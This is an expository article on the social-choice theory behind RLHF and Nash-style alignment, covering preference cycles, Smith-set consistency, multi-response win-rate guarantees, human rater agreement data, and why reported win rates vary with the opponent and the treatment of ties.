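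For three labellers and equally likely rankings, a more careful calculation gives the chance of a Condorcet winning response as about 2.78/√n − 2/n, which the table uses for ten or more responses. The last column combines the argument from groups of three with the fact that, without ties, there must be a cycle if no response is a Condorcet winner.

| Responses | Chance of a Condorcet winning response | Chance of a cycle |
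|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 68% | At least 32% |
| 100 | 26% | At least 84% |
| 1,000 | 9% | Over 99.99% |

The explicit upper bound that Liu and colleagues prove for the middle column is much looser. With three labellers, it falls below 100% only beyond about 10³⁰ responses, so it establishes little beyond the long-run rate. Their simulations agree with that rate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully represent human preferences, and that a Nash policy will usually be a mixture that includes some responses only a minority favours. How far these conclusions apply to real models depends on how closely random rankings resemble people's actual rankings.

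### What random rankings leave out

A panel's votes can contain cycles even when the preferences of the population it came from do not. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the reward. The population's preference probabilities therefore contain no cycle, and if a single response has the highest weight, it is a Condorcet winning response. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel votes on a very large number of responses.

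Suppose one response, the favourite, has a weight of 100 and each of 10,000 rivals has a weight of 1. A random labeller prefers the favourite to any given rival 99% of the time. If a panel of three labellers decides by majority vote, each rival wins with probability 0.0003, so about three of the 10,000 would beat the favourite. With a panel of 101 labellers, a rival would practically never win.

If all the weights are equal, the population is split 50–50 on every pair. Cycles still occur in large panels of labellers, but their majorities become tiny. With 1,001 labellers, the vote on a typical pair falls within about two percentage points of an even split. If a policy that always gave one response lost to a given rival, the margin would usually be small.

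The theorem applies directly if the panel is the whole population that matters, such as three experts whose votes decide what a model should write. For a model with millions of users, it is mainly a reason not to assume that a few people's votes represent the whole population's preferences.

Fixed limits on the weights are also restrictive because they mean that the number of serious competitors grows with the number of responses. This seems reasonable for birthday poems, but it is much less reasonable for a question with one correct answer, where most other possible texts are wrong or meaningless.

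Real labellers also share standards, which makes their rankings correlated. The Luce weights allow for a common preference, but the model treats each labeller's departures from it as independent. Liu and colleagues relax independence for a minority of labellers, who may have any rankings, even coordinated ones. A Condorcet winning response still becomes unlikely as long as more than half of the panel follows the Luce model.

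But if a majority has the same ranking, that group decides every vote. Its favourite is therefore a Condorcet winning response, and cycles cannot occur, no matter how many responses there are.

Raters can disagree widely about which answer is best without their majority preferences forming a cycle. Suppose they disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their own ideal length. The answer at the median rater's ideal length then beats every longer one, because everyone whose ideal is at or below the median prefers it. By the same reasoning, it beats every shorter one. Cycles become possible when raters give different weights to several qualities, such as length, warmth and detail.

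Random rankings are therefore a weak basis for saying how common cycles are among real users, although researchers have found cycles in real preferences.

### The group that no outsider beats

Even when there is no Condorcet winning response, some responses may still lose to every response in a top group. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the responses divide in exactly one way into ranked groups, each either a single response or a cycle. A majority prefers every response in a higher group to every response in a lower one. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, call the top group the Smith set.

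A Nash policy gives only responses in the Smith set. To prove this, suppose that a policy π sometimes gives responses outside the set. If all its responses are outside the set, any response in the set beats it. Otherwise, let π⁺ be the policy that draws from π and redraws until the response is in the set. π⁺ wins exactly half the time against π's responses in the set, since it gives them in the same proportions, and more than half the time against π's other responses. Overall, π⁺ beats π more than half the time, so π can't be a Nash policy.

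A response in the Smith set can still have zero probability under the Nash policy. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a single cycle, but the only Nash policy outputs three of them with probability 1/3 each and never outputs the fourth, which beats one of those three and loses to the other two.

A training method is Smith consistent if its solutions always stay within the Smith set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if training replaces each preference probability t with some other payoff Ψ(t). For payoffs that are continuous at one half, they prove that the method is Smith consistent exactly when

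Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The first part requires one player's gain over a tie to equal the other player's loss, and the second requires a majority defeat to be worth less than a tie. The plain preference probability and the log-odds satisfy both.

These conditions determine which responses a policy may give, but not how often it gives each one. In the Sunday example, using log-odds changes the Nash policy from 20%, 30% and 50% to about 19%, 29% and 52%. The new policy's guaranteed win rate is 0.496, slightly below half.

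The theorem also applies to errors in a preference model, because we can treat the model's estimate as Ψ(t). The estimates can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Smith set, provided that they favor the response the majority prefers and that the estimates for the two orders of a pair add up to one. Shi, Liu and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee the second condition.

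### Does RLHF find the Condorcet winning response?

A reward model fitted to plentiful data ranks responses by their average preference scores, so it can rank a Condorcet winning response second. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labellers. Two of them rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Three of the five prefer y₃ to both y₁ and y₂, so y₃ is the Condorcet winning response. But all five prefer y₁ to y₂, which gives y₁ a higher average score than y₃.

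| | Average preference score if the baseline gives each response equally often | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Always y₂ | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Always y₃ | 0.57 | 0.50 |

RLHF with a very small penalty would learn to give y₁. This is the right choice for a developer who wants the highest win rate over this baseline, though Liu and colleagues present it as a failure. The developer can't have both the highest win rate over the baseline and the highest guaranteed win rate.

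Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reply in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that typical training data avoid the problem. Because labels are expensive, developers usually collect only one per pair, so each recorded preference is 0 or 1. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label and one response wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward model ranks that response first, because no other response can have as many wins.

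The guarantee covers only the winner in the recorded labels. In the A, B, C example, if each pair gets one vote and the votes are independent, C would beat both A and B with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Under the same conditions, a response that 70% of raters prefer to each of nine rivals would beat all nine only 4% of the time. Reward models generalise across similar prompts, which reduces this noise but may bring back the ranking by average scores.

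When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing those labels with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. The rewards then rank responses by how many other responses they beat, so a Condorcet winning response always comes first. In the example with five labellers, y₃ has two majority wins, y₁ has one and y₂ has none. Xiao and colleagues describe the success of ordinary RLHF here as largely a by-product of paying for only one label per comparison.

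### Offering the user several responses

The limit of one half applies to a model that gives one response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a model that offers k responses and lets the user pick a favourite. They call a policy (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if, on every prompt and against every opponent that gives one response,

Pr[the user finds at least one of the k responses as good as the opponent's] ≥ f(k).

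The best general guarantee for k responses is f(k) = k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one response, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

The definition counts a tie between identical responses as a win for the model that offers several, so Cai and Zheng are in effect measuring how rarely a user would have been better off with the other model. If a question has only one acceptable answer, three copies of that answer can only tie with an opponent that also gives it. Under the usual rule that a tie is half a win, the guarantee would then be 0.5 however many copies the model offered.

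The proof for k = 3 uses a game with four players. Each player submits one response, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers that player's response to the other three. The rules are the same for every player, so the game has an equilibrium in which everyone draws responses from the same policy, π*, and no player can gain by switching to a different policy. At most one player can win each round, and all four have the same chance, so each wins at most a quarter of the time.

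We can treat three of the players as one model that draws three independent responses from π*, and the fourth as its opponent. In equilibrium, the fourth player can't raise its chance of winning above a quarter by switching policies. So at least three quarters of the time, the user finds one of the model's three responses at least as good as the opponent's. The same argument with k responses and k + 1 players proves the general result.

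No method can guarantee a higher win rate in general. Suppose there are N possible responses and users' rankings are completely random. If a model offers three responses, there is some response that it includes with probability at most 3/N. An opponent can give that response every time. When the model omits it, the opponent's response is the user's favourite of the four with probability 1/4. The model's win rate is therefore at most 3/4 + 3/(4N), which approaches 3/4 as N grows.

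Drawing several responses from an ordinary Nash policy can do much worse than drawing them from the equilibrium policy of the four-player game. Suppose 51% of users prefer y to z and the rest prefer z. The Nash policy always gives y, so three draws are all y, and an opponent that gives z wins 49% of the time. The equilibrium policy of the four-player game gives each response about half of the time, so its three draws all miss a given user's favourite only about one time in eight.

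The table compares the two policies for this case and for a case where 80% of users prefer y. The last column counts each tie as half a win.

| Share who prefer y | Guarantee with three draws from the Nash policy | Guarantee with three draws from the four-player policy | Guarantee with one draw from the four-player policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

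With an 80% majority, the four-player policy gives y only 61% of the time. That variety helps users who see three responses but hurts those who see one. Before training the model, developers would therefore need to know how many responses each user will see.

Nash policies don't always collapse this way. In the Sunday example, the Nash policy is already a mixture, and three draws from it guarantee 81%. The four-player policy guarantees 89%. It recommends going outdoors about 34% of the time, reading 29% and television 37%.

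The advantage shrinks if the opponent can also offer several responses. Against an opponent that offers two, three draws from the four-player policy guarantee a win rate of at least 1/2, and no method can guarantee more than 3/5 in general. Cai and Zheng don't determine where the best guarantee lies between 1/2 and 3/5.

The results are theoretical, and they ignore the time it takes users to read several responses. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second, small model could choose for the user, but the guarantee would then depend on how well that model predicted the user's taste. Training is also harder than in the two-player game, because no general theorem ensures that self-play with three or more players converges to an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove a weaker result for developers who keep every version of the policy from training, pick one at random for each prompt and draw all k responses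 from it. The guarantee then approaches k/(k + 1), and halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many training rounds.

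## Do real human preferences meet the conditions?

A win rate of one requires raters who always prefer the new model's answers to the baseline's. On ordinary pairs of answers, two raters typically agree between half and four fifths of the time. However, most of those pairs come from models of similar quality, so the disagreement is weak evidence of how raters would judge a much better answer.

### How often two raters agree

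Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while labellers who produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) had up to 10 annotators compare outputs from open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and agreement averaged about 70%.

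Few public datasets let anyone repeat the calculation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets rarely keep several raters' separate labels for the same pair. PRISM, a widely used collection, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts rating each of its 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs.

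Two smaller checks used three raters per pair. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students labeled 300 pairs of Chinese answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three chose the same label on 39.2% of samples, two of the three did on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. Two annotators drawn at random from the three would therefore agree on 57% of samples (0.392 + 0.525/3).

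| Source | Raters per pair | Options | Two raters agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boubdir and colleagues | Up to 10 | Either response, both good, both bad | About 70% |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | Either response, tie | 77–80% |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | Four labels | 57% |
| *Whose Gold?*, on MultiPref's experts | 2 | Five-point scale with a tie in the middle | 50% |

These figures are hard to compare, because agreement falls as raters get more labels to choose from. Suppose two raters always prefer the same response, but each independently calls a tie on a random 30% of pairs. They give the same label on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of pairs, although they never pick opposite winners. If we replace each tie with a coin toss, each rater votes for the preferred response 85% of the time, and they agree on 74.5% of pairs.

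Jin and colleagues drew answers from 65 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters and deliberately picked dissimilar answers. Their three raters also had similar backgrounds. Either fact could explain why agreement was so high.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets for *Diverging Preferences*, the most detailed study of these disagreements. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated equal scores as a tie, a difference of one as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

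Preferences on a pair count as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. Preferences diverge on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

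A diverging pair need not split people evenly. If 90% of people preferred the same response on every pair, four raters would still not all agree on 34% of pairs. That share grows with the number of raters.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories within four classes. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

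| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
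| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other explained in 53 words that the choice depends on the person. In another example, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response was an introduction in character, and the other was only a command prompt.

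Developers often take the majority vote on a pair and discard the minority's votes as noise. Zhang and colleagues argue against this because more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, on which people can reasonably differ. Far fewer involved errors in the responses, and even in those cases annotators may have noticed the same error and weighed it differently.

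Treating dissent as noise also affects the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority labels and found them about as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model still gave the higher-scoring response a 66% chance of winning on average. Training on every individual label lowered this to 58%, but comparing reward gaps still identified which of two pairs was the diverging one less than half the time. A reward model that predicted a range of opinions for each response identified it 62% of the time on MultiPref, and a similar model reached 65% on HelpSteer2.

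The case against pure noise is persuasive, but the evidence for stable individual tastes is indirect. Three of the paper's authors inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of each pair, and they agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). Nobody asked the same annotator to judge a pair twice. When two responses differ greatly in length, annotators might disagree because they have firm but different tastes, which a personalised model could satisfy, or because they are undecided and would vote differently on different days.

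### From agreement to preference probabilities

Agreement rates understate how large the majorities are. Suppose that a share m of the population prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two randomly chosen raters both pick it with probability m², and both pick the other with probability (1 − m)². If we write d for m − 0.5, their chance of agreeing is

m² + (1 − m)² = 0.5 + 2d².

Over a whole dataset, the agreement rate is therefore A = 0.5 + 2 · E[d²], while the average majority share is 0.5 + E[d]. Since d is at most 0.5, d² is at most d/2, and so the average majority share is at least A. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d². Together, these facts give

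A ≤ average majority share ≤ 0.5 + √((A − 0.5)/2).

An agreement rate of 0.73 corresponds to an average majority share between 0.73 and 0.84. The share is 0.73 if one response always wins in 46% of pairs and people are evenly split on the rest. It is 0.84 if every pair splits people 84 to 16, in which case no response always wins.

More raters per pair can distinguish these cases. The table gives the share of pairs on which the whole panel would agree.

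| Raters per pair | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | Unanimous on 46% of pairs, evenly split on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 46% |

Adding a third rater doesn't help, because the chance that three raters agree also depends only on the average of d². A fourth rater helps a little, and with ten it is easy to tell the two cases apart. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Such data could show whether raters are nearly unanimous on some prompts.

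Small panels can also exaggerate majorities. If three raters choose by coin toss, the average majority on the panel is 75%, although the population is evenly split. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, two people agreed 56.0% of the time and the average majority share was 65.2%. These figures are compatible, since the formula gives a majority share between 56% and 67% for that level of agreement, but the population's true majorities may be smaller than those on the panels. For one subset of the arguments, agreement of 51.5% implies a majority share of at most 58.7%, and the panels' average majority share was 59.3%, an excess that small panels could easily produce.

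The problem is worst when each pair has only one label, which Xiao and colleagues say is the usual case, because every pair then looks unanimous. If people actually split 84 to 16 on every pair, then 16% of the labels go against the majority, and there is no way to tell from the data which ones.

Such datasets still give a lower bound on the average majority share. In the long run, a program that sees only the request and the two responses can't predict a larger share of individual votes than the average majority share. Prolific, a company that supplies human raters, tried several ways of predicting its raters' choices and couldn't get above about 66%. The most accurate reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched 66% of individual labels on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The average majority share in these datasets is probably at least that high, and it could be considerably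 higher because the programs may miss qualities that people notice.

### Would a much better answer win every vote?

With an agreement rate of 73%, a policy that always gave the more popular response of each pair in the dataset could have a win rate of at most 84%. The win-rate ceiling could be higher, because it depends on the best response a policy could give, which might not be in any of those pairs.

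Two hypothetical populations show how much this matters. In the first, all raters share one ranking but vote against it 16% of the time on every pair. In the second, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the baseline's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. In both populations, two raters agree on 73% of the baseline's pairs.

| Share of the baseline's responses that a response outranks | Its win rate if 16% of votes always go against the ranking | Its win rate under Bradley-Terry |
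|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 97.7% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.84 | 0.98 |

No response wins more than 84% of the time in the first population, but a good enough response can win arbitrarily close to 100% of the time in the second. We can find out which population is closer to real raters by measuring how often raters agree on pairs with a large difference in quality, since agreement on ordinary pairs doesn't distinguish the two.

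Several results suggest that people disagree less when two responses differ more. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found that people were more consistent when one argument was much stronger than the other, although a judge model estimated the strengths. Prolific's measured quality gap was more than twice as large when raters had a clear winner. Boubdir and colleagues ranked pairs by how much the models' output probabilities differed. Among the 20% that differed most, they found up to 54% fewer ties than in a random sample.

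Raters may also disagree more when responses differ in kind but not in quality. For example, two competent essays on opposite sides of a political question could divide raters more than two bland summaries would. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that models' default responses are too alike to reveal how varied people's preferences are, so its dataset uses deliberately dissimilar candidates.

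In creative work, people may prefer a much better model's output only slightly more often than a weaker model's. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) collected human choices between marketing ideas and fitted a Bradley-Terry score for each model. By these scores, the top model would beat the lowest-ranked one in only about 61% of comparisons. This is an average over the ideas the models produced, so an outstanding idea might still win far more often.

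Raters may also overlook what makes an answer better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are similar in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by an attention factor, so a large difference that few people notice still gives a probability near 0.5 that raters prefer the better answer.

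Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The participants' sensitivity varied by a factor of six. According to the fitted curves, at the largest difference tested, the least sensitive person chose correctly about 79% of the time and the most sensitive almost always. The task had a correct answer, so the result shows only that inattention can keep a clearly better option from winning every vote, even when taste plays no part.

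To measure the ceiling directly, researchers would start with prompts from ordinary use. For each prompt, they would collect the strongest answers they could find from experts, much better models and many samples from the baseline. One group of raters would choose the best answer, and a second group would compare it with new samples from the baseline. A second group is needed because the chosen answer may have won the first round partly by luck. If the second group preferred it in all of 300 independent votes, researchers could be 95% confident that its loss rate was below 1%.

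The result would be a lower bound on the ceiling, since a better answer might exist. To look for an upper limit, researchers could test candidates of increasing quality and see whether the win rate levels off. A plateau at 85% across many kinds of prompt would be much stronger evidence for a low ceiling than any agreement rate on existing pairs.

### Testing for cycles and the Bradley-Terry model

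Xing also tested the Bradley-Terry model on human votes. The model requires log-odds to add up along any chain of comparisons. In the A, B, C example they don't quite add up, but majority preferences still form a consistent ranking, so Bradley-Terry can fail without a Condorcet cycle.

The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons, dropped the 31% that were ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It is 0.2% in the A, B, C example with equal weights.

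The cyclic share of the human votes was 4.2%. With sampling noise alone, the share would average about 2.5% and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so Xing rejects the hypothesis that a single score per model generated the votes. But the misfit is tiny. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise, and a vote can carry at most one bit.

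The result also depends on how Xing treated ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the evidence to p = 0.06. No individual loop of three models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of loops, so the test doesn't establish that the majority preferences among any particular three models form a cycle.

More importantly, the test compares models, not individual responses. Each model's record averages over many prompts and voters, and Xing acknowledges that this averaging can create a cyclic component. Bradley-Terry could therefore hold on every prompt and still fail for the averages. Cycles on individual prompts could also cancel out in the averages.

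Looking for Condorcet cycles among responses would require far more votes per prompt than existing datasets have. To distinguish a 55% majority from an even split by two standard errors, researchers need about 400 votes on a pair of responses. Five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, so testing a single prompt would take about 4,000 votes.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built its "cyclic preference" dataset from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and created the cycles by using a different quality for each comparison. The dataset can test whether a preference model is able to learn a cycle, but it provides no evidence that human raters have cyclic preferences.

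Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual people, mostly with choices between gambles. An influential review, *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), reconsidered data from more than 20 studies and found no unambiguous evidence that individuals violate transitivity. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, then designed gambles specifically to produce cycles. Suppose that three gambles each pay one of three equally likely prizes:

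- X pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Y pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Z pays 3, 5 or 7.

If the gambles are drawn independently, X pays more than Y, Y pays more than Z, and Z pays more than X, each with probability 5/9. Someone who chooses whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna used gambles based on this idea and found that such a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices.

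*Testing Transitivity* used the same kind of design but had each person answer every question 60 times, over 30 sessions, to separate real cycles from careless errors. Of 22 participants, 7 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their underlying preferences changed during the study. So people can have cyclic preferences, but these gambles were designed to produce them, which makes the results a poor estimate of how often cycles occur when people compare a language model's answers.

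Cycles are better documented in model judges, the language models that many developers use in place of human raters. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found cycles within AlpacaEval, which automatically compares models with a baseline. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers but tested only model judges for transitivity.

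*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judge models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of documents had a cycle in at least one of the 56 possible groups of three summaries. These figures are not evidence about people, whose votes may have different errors.

### What a model could gain by knowing the user

Suppose 60% of users always prefer response y to the baseline's answer, and the other 40% always prefer response z to it. Each group also prefers the baseline's answer to the other group's favourite. A model that gives everyone the same answer wins at most 60% of the time, by always giving y. Mixing y and z lowers the win rate. A model given each user's group can give everyone their favourite and win every comparison. A model that identifies the group correctly 80% of the time, and answers accordingly, wins 80% of comparisons.

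Suppose 60% of users always prefer y to the baseline's answer and the other 40% always prefer the baseline's. Two raters would then agree only 52% of the time, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. They would also agree 52% of the time if every user had the same mild preference for y and chose it with probability 0.6 on each occasion, but then knowing the user would be useless for that comparison. We can distinguish the two cases by asking the same people again, though not by measuring agreement between people. Everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, but only 52% would in the second.

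More generally, let pᵢ be the probability that person i prefers the first response in a pair. If each person's two votes are independent given pᵢ, then

repeat agreement − agreement between people = 2 · Var(pᵢ),

where the variance is across people and the two agreement rates refer to the same pairs. Suppose that two people agree 73% of the time and one person repeats a choice 90% of the time. By the formula for majority shares, a model that always picked the population's favourite in each pair would win between 73% and 84% of votes. One that knew each person's usual choice would win between 90% and 95%. The remaining 5% to 10% would come from people who change their minds.

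*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test on real pairs of responses. Ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If this figure were exact, a model that knew each person's usual choice could win only 68% to 80% of votes on those pairs.

That would leave a lot of randomness that personalisation can't remove, but the estimate is rough. Its standard error is at least five percentage points, and the scale had an "about the same" option, which may account for some of the changes. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" response. The study also has no comparable figure for agreement between people, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste.

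Researchers now have better data for testing whether a personalised model wins more often. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives a model more examples to learn a person's preferences from. The dataset is not itself evidence that personalisation leads to more wins. The causes of divergence that Zhang and colleagues identified hint at where the gains might be. Length was a factor in 38% of diverging MultiPref pairs, or about 15% of all pairs, and a model could learn a user's preferred length or be told it.

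When a request is unclear, the model can ask for clarification. Underspecified requests contributed to 20% of the pairs on which raters disagreed in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. These are about 8% and 5% of all pairs, so clarifying questions could help with only a small share of ordinary requests. The estimates come from small samples and leave out unclear requests on which the raters agreed.

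Comparing single replies also hides the benefit of asking a clarifying question. The rater sees one model's question and the other's answer, but not the better answer the first model could give after the user replies. Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge gave clarifying replies an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several interpretations. The clarifying reply also lost five of six comparisons on unclear requests from another benchmark. Models made these judgments, and users might rate clarifying replies higher.

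To measure the gain fairly, evaluators would let the user answer the question and then compare the two finished conversations. In the example with y and z, a model that asks which kind of answer the user wants could win every comparison. If 10% of users would rather have any immediate answer than a question, it would still win 90%, well above the 60% it could win by giving everyone the same response.

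## Why do some models report win rates above 90%?

When people compare a preference-trained model with its own supervised baseline, the preference-trained model typically wins between 60% and 75% of the time. Higher figures tend to come from using a weaker opponent, using a language model as the judge, or leaving out ties. Each can change the win rate a lot even when the model stays the same. In one 2026 experiment, the same human votes give a win rate of 51%, 71% or 85%, depending on how we count ties.

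### Human votes on a model and its own baseline

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers compared the models' summaries with those written by the original posters. After preference training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times larger won 43%. Both figures are win rates against human-written summaries, not against the supervised baseline.

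Their larger final model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had a KL divergence of 14 nats from its baseline. At that divergence, the KL limit on the win rate is within 0.0001 percentage points of 100%, so it had no practical effect.

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate, reported two years later, did come from a direct comparison with a supervised baseline. The margin of plus or minus two points is a 95% confidence interval, about what 1,900 independent votes would give. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, which Ouyang and colleagues take as evidence that the models had not simply overfitted to the training labellers' preferences.

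In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) measured the gain on two tasks. They had people rank several models' responses to each prompt, without ties, and computed pairwise win rates from the rankings. The table gives the win rates over the supervised baseline.

| Source of the reward | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 73% | 64% |
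| Reward model trained on a language model's preferences | 71% | 63% |
| Scores directly from a language model | 74% | 66% |

The task mattered more than the source of the reward. On a third dataset, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful gain once Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

Win rates were dropped for harmlessness because so many pairs of responses were equally safe. Raters judged 64% of the baseline's responses harmless. If raters cared about nothing else, a model that was always harmless would beat the other 36% and tie with the rest, for a win rate of only 68% when ties count as half a win.

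Two studies from 2026 are smaller and less decisive. In one, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, assessors compared a supervised fine-tuned model with a version further trained with DPO. They preferred the DPO version in 28.0% of judgments, with ties and "both fail" verdicts included in the total. The paper calls the improvement statistically inconclusive. DPO improved the answers on somewhat more prompts than it made worse.

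*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had human raters compare a model trained by reinforcement learning with the base model, without telling them which was which. The trained model won 50.7% of comparisons by majority verdict and lost 8.7%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 comparisons, and the raters were not experts, so the paper treats the result as a rough check.

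None of these studies measured the win-rate ceiling. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate is well below the 84% limit for a policy that always gives the more popular response in each labelled pair, but InstructGPT's actual ceiling could have been lower. If the baseline had already answered half of the requests as well as anyone could, no model could have won more than 75% of comparisons.

### Weaker opponents

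InstructGPT's 85% win rate over the original GPT-3 fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons against a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, and 79% against one fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection.

We can't reliably convert a win rate against one opponent into a win rate against another. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline. Combining those odds with InstructGPT's odds against the same baseline under Bradley-Terry gives InstructGPT a predicted win rate of 87% over the FLAN model. In the direct comparison, InstructGPT won 78% of the time, plus or minus four points. The same calculation predicts a win rate of 88% over the T0 model, but the actual rate was 79%.

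Lee and colleagues also compared their models with human-written summaries. The model trained on human preferences beat those summaries 80% of the time, compared with 73% against its own baseline. An opponent can also be unusually strong. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) used GPT-4 to compare dialogue models with the responses that human raters had chosen in Anthropic's preference data. The supervised model won 46.2% of these comparisons, and the best preference-trained model won 59.0%.

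Automatic leaderboards such as AlpacaEval test every model against the same opponent, which makes the entries easier to compare. But the opponent stays fixed while new models improve, so the top win rates rise over time, and a score of 95% may mainly reflect how old the opponent is.

### Flipped votes and ties

Suppose a rater sometimes misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button, so that each vote has a probability e of recording the opposite of the rater's preference. If the true win rate is W, a share W(1 − e) of comparisons are wins that stay wins, and a share (1 − W)e are losses that become wins. The observed win rate is therefore

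W(1 − e) + (1 − W)e = e + (1 − 2e)W.

With e = 0.1, even a model that every rater always prefers would score 0.90, and a model with a true win rate of 0.79 would score about 0.73. If votes flip at random less than half the time, the observed win rate can't exceed 1 − e, apart from sampling error, so an observed win rate of 95% implies that at most about 5% of votes were flipped.

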